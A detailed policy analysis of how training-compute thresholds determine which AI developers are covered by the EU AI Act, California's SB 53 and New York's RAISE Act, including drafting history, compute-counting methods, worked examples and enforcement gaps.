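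The version of the bill that the committee analyzed in July 2025 had a temporary compute threshold, as the executive order had. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation, and the 10^26 test would apply until that happened.

The drafters told the Attorney General what to consider, including thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers could work out in advance if they were covered, and whether outsiders could check. The Attorney General could not extend the definition to developers with fewer resources, or to those far behind the frontier, even after finding that they might create substantial catastrophic risk. In that case, the Attorney General had to report to the legislature with a proposal.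 Even this version fell well short of the EU's power of designation, because the Attorney General could have redefined a class of well-funded companies but could not have designated a dangerous model from a small company.

The July draft of SB 53 was also less rigid about individual models. Its duties covered a large developer's foundation models in general, including those below 10^26, but the developer had to describe how, if at all, it excluded models from its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. This was the closest SB 53 came to a rebuttal procedure, although the developer would have decided for itself which models to exclude and would only have had to publish its reasoning.

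The amendments of 5 September removed all of this. They limited the law to models above the threshold and took away the Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department may propose criteria based on capability instead of compute or revenue. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, these changes were among several made "to address opposition concerns".

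Opponents still objected to the revenue test in the trigger, as well as to the penalties, the whistleblower rules and the protection of trade secrets, among other things. The committee had proposed a $100 million revenue test in July to avoid burdening start-ups, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with highly capable models, and quoted a warning from the governor's working group against thresholds based on developer size.

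The trade groups overstated their case by saying the bill excludes smaller companies. A company with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer and still has to report incidents. But the trade groups had a point about enforcement, because the civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The state cannot use it to fine the smaller company for failing to report.

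### The RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with a more complicated trigger than California's. In the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of the following:

- (a) a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- (b) a model made by distilling one that met condition (a), at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

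The developer would have calculated the compute cost of the final training run alone, using the average published U.S. price of cloud computing when training began.

The $100 million test would often have mattered more than the number of operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. If the price of computation kept halving every two years, that figure would have reached about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026 and kept rising without any decision by the legislature.

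Condition (b) covered models trained with much less compute. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. An earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill had no minimum cost for distilled models.

The clause was narrower than it looks because the duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause would mostly have covered the smaller models that leading companies make from their own larger ones.

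Governor Hochul responded to the bill with a proposal that repeated SB 53 almost word for word, and the sponsors initially rejected it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The two sides then agreed to a chapter amendment, a common arrangement in Albany in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

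She wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This criticism applies better to the original bill's duties than to its trigger. The duty to take "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk was vague, but the definition of a frontier model was more detailed than the one that replaced it.

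A better explanation for the new trigger is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that she called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because companies working across state lines would face more consistent rules.

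Besides the distillation clause, the sponsors lost a test that would have identified covered companies by their spending on compute. They had wanted this test because an AI company can raise billions from investors while earning little. City & State reports that it would also have caught developers in countries such as China, where revenues tend to be lower. The sponsors also lost a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

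The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire original article and defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the remaining differences. The main ones are the reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations, and a requirement that large frontier developers file a statement of ownership and contacts and help pay for the office that supervises them. New York also exempts in-state universities doing academic research.

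The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original law was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it. That date fell about a week before she signed the amendment, so the original trigger may technically have been in force for a few days in March 2026.

The amendment, which most accounts describe as a weakening of the Act, does weaken it for the largest companies but also extends it to some smaller ones. A company that spent $84 million on a single model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the original Act, because it had spent less than $100 million. Under the amended Act, it is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report and report incidents.

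### What a developer can still dispute

None of the three instruments has a rebuttal procedure, but a developer can still dispute some facts. Under either state law, it can argue that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, that its revenue was below $500 million, or that its model is not a foundation model. In New York, it can also argue that nobody developed, deployed or operated the model in the state. A company that uses 3 × 10^26 operations on a model that only predicts the weather has a good case that the model is not a foundation model, since it is neither general nor adaptable to many tasks. The EU's test for a general-purpose model is similar, and a provider can contest that too.

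A developer whose model is weak despite its high training compute can also say so publicly. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must publish a summary of the results. There it can report that the model falls well below its own thresholds and needs no special safeguards. In the EU, a provider could use the same evidence to be released from its extra duties. In California and New York, the duties still apply but are easier to meet, and the developer does not have to persuade an official first.

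The authorities have no discretion over individual models either. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, cannot require one about a foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous the model may be. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act, but the Act gives it no express power to change the definition of a frontier model or designate a model as one.

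California's legislators knew about the EU's alternative, since the Assembly committee's analysis quoted the working group report's passage on the Commission's power to look beyond compute. The legislature adopted the idea of reviewing the test regularly but not the power to designate a model.

| Version | Test for the model | Who could change the test | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties under the proposed rule |
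| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million | Board of Frontier Models | 10% of the model's compute cost; 30% for repeat offences |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Any foundation model of a developer that had passed 10^26 | Attorney General, from 2027 | Not yet specified |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Legislature | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Legislature | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
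| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Legislature | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

### Penalties and federal preemption

The penalties shrank during drafting even more than the triggers did. The September amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul pressed for much lower penalties in New York than the legislature had passed. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine at least fifteen times as large for a company of that size.

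New York's amended Act has the same gap as SB 53, because the attorney general can seek these civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The amended Act also drops the original's express provision for the attorney general to seek an injunction. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing its ownership statement, but the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For companies with billions in revenue, the risk of public embarrassment is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

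Both laws still stood in early December 2026, although the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws for a year. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome, and a bipartisan House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not enacted any such measure, and the privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

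## How is training compute counted, and which laws would cover the same model?

Each of these laws depends on a training compute total that the developer calculates. The European Commission has published several pages on how to calculate it. California and New York give developers a single sentence. Two careful developers could read that sentence differently and get different totals for the same model.

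### Two ways to estimate the total

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods, although a provider may use any method that is accurate enough. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

- *C* is the training compute, in FLOP.
- *N* is the number of chips.
- *L* is the time they run, in seconds.
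- *H* is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. A provider that uses several kinds of chip takes a weighted average.
- *U* is the average utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips actually reach.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The Commission illustrates the method with an unnamed image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours of use on A100 chips, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. It assumes 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, which gives a total of about 10^23 FLOP.

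Utilisation is the easiest term to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs less than half the operations it could. A developer who enters 95% instead of the correct 45% will more than double its compute total.

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

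*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. A developer that runs the same data through the model several times counts the tokens each time. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

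The approximation holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so using the total parameter count would greatly overestimate their training compute.

The two methods should roughly agree, but the chips also do work that the Commission excludes. For example, many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them raises the count from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. A developer that measures chip usage has to subtract the extra operations, or it will overstate its total by up to a third.

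### What the EU counts

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then sort the common cases:

| Activity | Counted? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | Always |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model writes) | Yes, including samples the developer discards | The developer needs all the samples to find the good ones |
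| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may look the same as any other public data |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No | |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No | |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | They measure the model without improving it |
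| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | Only people learn from them |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the compute total. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

The rules for counting compute from other developers' models are harder to justify. A developer that starts from another model's weights must count all the compute used to train them, while one that trains on the same model's answers (distillation) counts only the compute used to generate those answers, although it may end up with much of the same ability. Distillation therefore leaves a gap in the EU's coverage.

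It is also unclear how much of the compute used after release counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes methods that improve a model "prior to deployment", but the Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. A provider that crosses 10^25 only through training after release could argue that the Commission has gone further than the Act.

The Commission uses a narrower count for the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Providers include only compute that directly updates the parameters, so they leave out compute used to generate synthetic data.

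An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this much error partly because providers often have to estimate before training is complete. Providers must also document their assumptions and how uncertain the result is.

The 30% margin does not change the threshold. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even though the true total might be 8 × 10^24, while one whose honest estimate is just under 10^25 does not, though its true total might be almost 1.3 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be within the permitted margin but on the other side of the threshold.

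### What the state laws count

Executive Order 14110 inspired the compute thresholds in many American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. California and New York adopted the order's threshold and added a sentence on how to count compute. As the California Department of Technology quotes it, the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate used the same words in the amended RAISE Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats the two compute tests as identical.

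The state laws count reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers, whether it happens before or after release. The EU is less clear on this point. Developers now use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, so a law that counted only the original training run would miss a growing part of the total.

The sentence leaves out most of the other questions that the Commission answers. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or failed runs, and it gives no estimation method or margin of error. The word "include" suggests that the list is not complete, which makes it harder to argue that unlisted items are excluded.

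These omissions matter only near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and another 10^25 on generating private data. Under the EU's rules, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. In California, the model is over the threshold only if generating the data was part of the "original training run", and either reading is reasonable. New York's new office could probably settle the point by regulation, but California's legislature gave no agency the power to do so.

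### Model A: a large model between the thresholds

Model A is an invented dense language model with 400 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, so pre-training takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware formula gives the same answer, about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed for twelve weeks. The developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on private synthetic data, which brings the total to 6.6 × 10^25.

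In the EU, pre-training alone takes model A past the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of planning the run, and can try to rebut the presumption. Even the lowest total that the 30% margin allows, 4.6 × 10^25, is well over the threshold.

Neither state law covers model A, because its total training compute is below 10^26 operations whether generating the synthetic data counts (6.6 × 10^25) or not (5.6 × 10^25). Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on the model either. It also would not have required one on the cluster, because a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second.

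More reinforcement learning could still bring model A under the state laws later, without a new pre-training run. The model would reach the threshold after another 3.4 × 10^25 operations if the synthetic data counts, or 4.4 × 10^25 if it does not.

### Model B: a small model with a large teacher

A company trains model B on the outputs of a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train model B and 10^24 to generate the data with the teacher. The company has no connection with the teacher's developer and keeps the data private.

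Under the Commission's rules, the company leaves out the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations but includes the compute used to generate the data. The total is 9 × 10^24, which is 10% below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American ones. Model B still counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, because it generates text and its own training took far more than 10^23 operations. The company must therefore meet the basic duties, such as having a copyright policy, but the systemic-risk duties apply only if the Commission designates the model.

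With an error of 30%, though, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Such an error could easily happen, because the company does not know how large the teacher is. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 10^24 operations would produce about 500 billion tokens from a teacher with a trillion active parameters. If the teacher is three times that size, generating the data took 3 × 10^24 operations and model B's total is 1.1 × 10^25.

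If 9 × 10^24 was the company's honest best estimate, it would have done nothing wrong by not reporting. But the Act sets the threshold by the compute actually used, and the Commission's guidelines cannot change that. If the company later learns that the model crossed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission could also argue that the systemic-risk duties had applied since the crossing, though it would be harsh to fine a company for an error within the range the Commission had allowed.

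The answer might also change if the teacher's developer had made model B. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that reading, model B could be a version of the teacher and belong to the systemic-risk class no matter how little compute it used. The guidelines do not specify whether this applies to a smaller model that the developer trains from scratch on the teacher's answers.

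The original RAISE Act had a clause on distilled models, which New York dropped before the final version. Under the text of Senate bill S. 6953-B, four questions would have decided the matter:

1. Was the teacher itself a frontier model? It had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, it cost $140 million, so it qualified.
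2. Did model B cost more than $5 million? Only the final training run counted towards the cost, which leaves out the generated data. The remaining 8 × 10^24 operations cost $5.6 million, so model B just qualified.
3. Was the technique "knowledge distillation"? The Act defined this as supervised learning that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A company could have argued that its model was much weaker than the teacher.
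4. Was the company a "large developer"? It had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and this company spent $5.6 million.

Model B would therefore have been a frontier model whose developer had no duties. If the teacher's developer had made it, the same model would have needed a written safety protocol before release. Even that result would not have lasted if compute prices kept halving every two years, because the cost of training model B would have fallen below $5 million after about four months.

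| Law | Model A (6.6 × 10^25) | Model B (9 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Basic duties only, unless the true total is above 10^25 or the Commission designates it |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as originally passed | Not covered | Frontier model at 2024 prices, but duties only if its developer had spent more than $100 million |

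### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own, so the laws also need a rule for when they become responsible for the modified model. The European Commission regards a company as the modified model's provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

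The threshold depends on the original model because the same change takes more compute on a larger one. Training a model of 400 billion parameters on a given data set takes ten times as many operations as training one of 40 billion. A fixed number would therefore cover minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones.

If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the one-third test as quite high, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet it for now.

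A company that knows model A took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train can use up to 2.2 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider. Under the fallback, a company that cannot find out the training figure becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much. The original developer can therefore raise its customers' limit by publishing the figure.

If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. Otherwise, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification.

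The one-third test can also leave a model above 10^25 operations with nobody responsible for reporting it. Model B's own training took 8 × 10^24 operations, so another company that modifies it becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 2.7 × 10^24. If the company uses 2 × 10^24, the modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations, including those for the generated data. But the company is not its provider, and model B's original developer still has a model at 9 × 10^24. If the company uses 3 × 10^24, it becomes a provider and has to count the compute that went into the weights it started from. That brings its total to 1.2 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission.

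American legislators have treated modified models differently. A version of SB 1047 described in a California State Assembly analysis covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no separate test for fine-tuning. They define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. This most naturally means that the developer must use that much compute itself, although the sentence on how to count compute refers to the "original training run", which leaves some room for argument.

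Whether a company is covered depends on which of the three approaches applies. Suppose a company adapts the 2 × 10^26 teacher using 7 × 10^25 operations. That is more than a third of the teacher's training compute, so the company becomes a provider in the EU. SB 1047 would also have covered it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act it has no duties, even though the model it releases took 2.7 × 10^26 operations in total to train.

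### Who can check the figure

Only providers that notify the Commission send it a compute estimate, but the Commission can request information from other providers too. Providers that have to keep technical documentation must record the compute they used, so the Commission could ask the developer of model B for its calculation.

Checking the calculation is harder. With access to a model's weights, the Commission can count the parameters and confirm *P*, but it needs training logs or records from the company that supplied the chips to find out how many tokens the developer trained on. A cloud company knows how much computation its customer bought but not how the customer used it. Its figure includes evaluations and failed experiments that the model's provider may leave out, so it gives an upper limit on the countable compute used on that cloud, not the model's total.

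The Commission also has few people for this work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's first formal requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An employee who knows that a company has understated its compute may be a better source than any audit. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

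In the American states, a developer does not have to report its compute figure to anybody, and the transparency reports that frontier developers publish need not include it. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 files nothing, and the state has no routine way to discover a mistake. The attorney general could demand records in an investigation but would first need a reason to suspect the company. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, which might have provided such a reason, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the California State Assembly (2025).

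New York's office can decide what information goes into the disclosure statements it collects, so it could ask for compute figures. But only large frontier developers have to file these statements, and they have already accepted that they are above the threshold.

When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The department could ask the legislature to require developers to report training compute above a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 operations, so the state would at least know which models to check.

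## How early and how surely can a developer know it is covered?

When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it has to consider how they affect a developer's ability to find out whether the law applies. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for definitions that allow earlier and simpler determinations and are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

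Nothing on this list concerns stability, and the department's main task, keeping the definitions up to date with technology, works against it. But a company that expects to sell a model for years also needs to know whether the answer will last. Any trigger therefore has to face four questions:

- Can a developer tell before training?
- Can it tell without asking anyone?
- Can an outsider check?
- Will the answer last?

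The answers depend heavily on how far the model is from the threshold.

### Far above the threshold

A planned training run of 3 × 10^26 operations is three times the American threshold and thirty times the EU's, so no dispute about what to count could change whether it crosses either one. The company knows this as soon as it reserves the chips. In the EU, it then has two weeks to notify the Commission, while in California it becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. Outsiders could often work out that the run crosses the thresholds too, since it would keep about 160,000 A100 chips busy for ten weeks at full speed, and few companies own or rent that many.

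For this company, the EU presumption works much like a fixed threshold. The company has to notify whether or not it plans to contest, and contesting does not suspend its duties. The right to contest adds uncertainty, but apart from the cost of preparing a case, it can only improve the company's position. If the Commission rejects the case, the company is otherwise in the same position as under a fixed threshold.

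Suppose the systemic-risk duties cost a provider €4 million a year, it expects to sell the model for three years, and a decision on its challenge takes six months. Winning would save it about €10 million. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the challenge is worth about €1 million on average and makes sense only if it costs less than that to prepare. The provider can estimate the other figures, but because the Commission has published no decisions and has no deadline, it can't estimate its chance of success or the length of the wait, so it has to budget as if it will lose.

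Most of the AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope. Recital 97, quoted in the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to help its own researchers could therefore find support in the recital for being either exempt or covered.

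It is also unclear which duties, apart from notification, apply while a model is in development. Orrick notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify this but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. SB 53 is clearer here because its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on whether the company releases the model.

### Close to the threshold

The EU gives developers near the threshold more guidance than the American states do, but it cannot remove the uncertainty. Because of the 30% margin for error, a provider whose estimate is close to 10^25 cannot be sure which side its model is on. The EU AI Office's consultation paper had proposed accepting approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. An overall margin of that size would have narrowed the uncertain range to roughly 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25, but few developers could estimate an unfinished run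 so precisely. The wider margin makes it easier for providers to produce an acceptable estimate, though it leaves them less sure that the estimate is accurate.

A provider in this range can at least ask the AI Office, since the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with it during training. An informal reply is not a ruling, but it comes from the office that would investigate.

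California and New York give a developer near 10^26 one sentence on how to count compute and no procedure for getting a ruling in advance. Suppose a developer passes 10^26 only if the compute used to generate its private synthetic data counts. It can treat the model as covered, which for a smaller company mostly means publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents. Or it can decide that this compute does not count and learn whether it was right only if the attorney general sues. A court might settle the question earlier through a declaratory judgment, but courts normally require an actual dispute first.

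This uncertainty is a real problem only for the few companies whose largest model is close to the threshold. A developer that has trained a model well above 10^26 is already a frontier developer, so a doubtful count on its next model affects only the duties specific to that model.

In the EU, a company that adapts another developer's model usually becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This makes it harder for the company to know whether it is covered, because it may need to ask the original developer for that number. The AI Office's draft instead used a third of the legal threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk, which a company could compare with its own compute without knowing the original model's. The final version keeps this fixed figure only as a fallback. Its main test measures the size of a change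 better, but fewer companies can apply it without outside information.

The draft would also have covered a company that modified someone else's model and pushed it past 10^25, provided the company knew or could "reasonably be expected to know" how much compute had gone into the original. Dropping this test meant companies would not have to argue about what they should have known, but it also helped create a gap that lets a modified model pass 10^25 without anyone having to report it.

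The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. But size gives developers more certainty, because a company knows last year's revenue and cannot measure the risk of a model it has not built. The AI Office took a similar view on the narrower question of how to identify general-purpose models. It found benchmarks "still too immature" for the job and called compute an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

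Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commended the governor's working group for recognising that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion. Separate criteria make sense for accuracy, since a law on discrimination and a law on catastrophic risk concern different systems. But each added threshold puts more developers close to one. The EU already has compute tests at 10^23, at 10^25 and at a third of the original model's total, and a company could be far from two of them but too close to the third to be sure whether it is covered.

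### Well below the threshold

A developer that has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations can be certain that California's and New York's laws do not cover the model. Neither state can extend its law to the model without new legislation, however capable it turns out to be.

In the EU, a developer whose model is below the compute threshold cannot rule out the extra duties, because the Commission can designate any general-purpose model. A provider above the threshold is presumed to have those duties, so its only uncertainty is whether they will be lifted.

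Three things limit the risk to developers of being designated unexpectedly. A newly designated provider has no obligations for the period before designation. The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a right to be heard before a decision that harms them, so a provider should get some warning. The Commission's evaluation unit is small and would probably concentrate on models that stand out.

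Developers can also judge for themselves how likely they are to be covered. A developer whose model trails the leading models on every test is unlikely to be. A company like the developer of model B, which was distilled from a much stronger model, is more likely to be covered, but it will know how good its model is only after training, which is late for a company with no safety team to start preparing. Risk assessments and security measures can take months, but the Act gives a newly designated provider no extra time. The provider would have to rely on the Commission's stated intention to be "collaborative, staged, and proportionate".

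The AI Office's draft guidelines presumed that a model above 10^22 operations was general-purpose and that one below it was not, and evidence could overturn either presumption. A similar rule at 10^25 would have helped small developers by giving them a presumption in their favour, while still letting the Commission designate a dangerous model. The Act has no such rule, and the final guidelines dropped the language of presumptions even for the lower threshold. The closest equivalent is the Commission's online assurance that the extra duties can wait until designation.

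### How far a provider can rely on the guidelines

The European Commission says its guidelines provide legal certainty but are "not legally binding". It warns that it will always have to assess individual cases. These statements are compatible because the guidelines give developers good protection against the Commission but little against anyone else.

Only the Commission enforces these duties, so a provider that follows the Commission's published interpretation is unlikely to be fined for doing so. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that left out the compute for its reward models, as the guidelines allow, could rely on that principle if the Commission tried to fine it.

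The principle helps less when the dispute is about what the Act means, since the Court interprets the Act for itself. Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations equals the best in the world and contributes to a serious accident, and the victims sue the developer in a national court. They could argue that the model had high-impact capabilities from the start, so the developer should have assessed the risks. The Commission's decision not to enforce the duties below 10^25 would not bind that court. The guidelines also exclude other EU laws from their scope, "including on liability".

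The Commission can also withdraw or amend the guidelines, and it has warned that its list of uncounted compute may change as technology evolves. In California, the law's sentence on counting binds everyone but leaves many questions unanswered. New York's new office could offer both detail and legal force if it issued regulations on counting.

### Procedural rights and fines

If the Commission plans to reject a provider's case, the provider is entitled to a hearing, access to its file and written reasons. It can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, although under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the provider's duties. These rights protect against arbitrary decisions, but they don't let a provider know in advance whether it is covered. They would help other providers more if the Commission published its reasons.

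*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, which the Commission had explained in its guidelines twelve days before the article appeared. A deadline and some worked examples would have given developers more certainty.

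The procedure for fines is better defined. Under the European Commission's regulation of July 2026, a provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted file. These rules do not apply to classification, so a provider facing a fine for failing to notify has firmer procedural guarantees than one that notified on time and is waiting for an answer.

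Under the regulation, the Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. For a continuing breach, the period begins only when the breach ends. If the courts regard a failure to notify as continuing, a provider that wrongly believes it is below 10^25 will not start the period until it notifies.

These details matter because the fines are large. A fine of 3% of global turnover would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, and the €15 million alternative is 15% of turnover for one with €100 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that its provider broke the rules. California's penalties are much smaller, and the attorney general has to win them in court.

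Uncertainty about the compute count therefore leads to over-inclusion in the EU, where an unsure provider has a strong reason to notify anyway, and to under-inclusion in California, where a developer has a much weaker reason to treat itself as covered. A provider in the EU is also unlikely to be excused for not knowing that it is covered. Mätzler concludes from the AI Office's first requests for information that the office expects providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves.

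### Whether the answer lasts

Training compute is cumulative, so a model's total can rise but never fall. Under a fixed line, a model that is covered stays covered unless the legislature changes the law, and a model that is not covered comes in only if its developer trains it further or the legislature acts. In the EU, more events can change a model's status:

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
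|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Can bring the model in | Can bring the model in |
| An authority decides on the individual model | Can bring it in or release it | Not possible |
| An authority changes the threshold | Possible through a delegated act | Not possible without the legislature |
| Competitors' models overtake it | Can help the provider's case for release | No effect |
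| The developer's revenue passes $500 million, or a large company buys it | No effect on classification | Heavier duties for a frontier developer |

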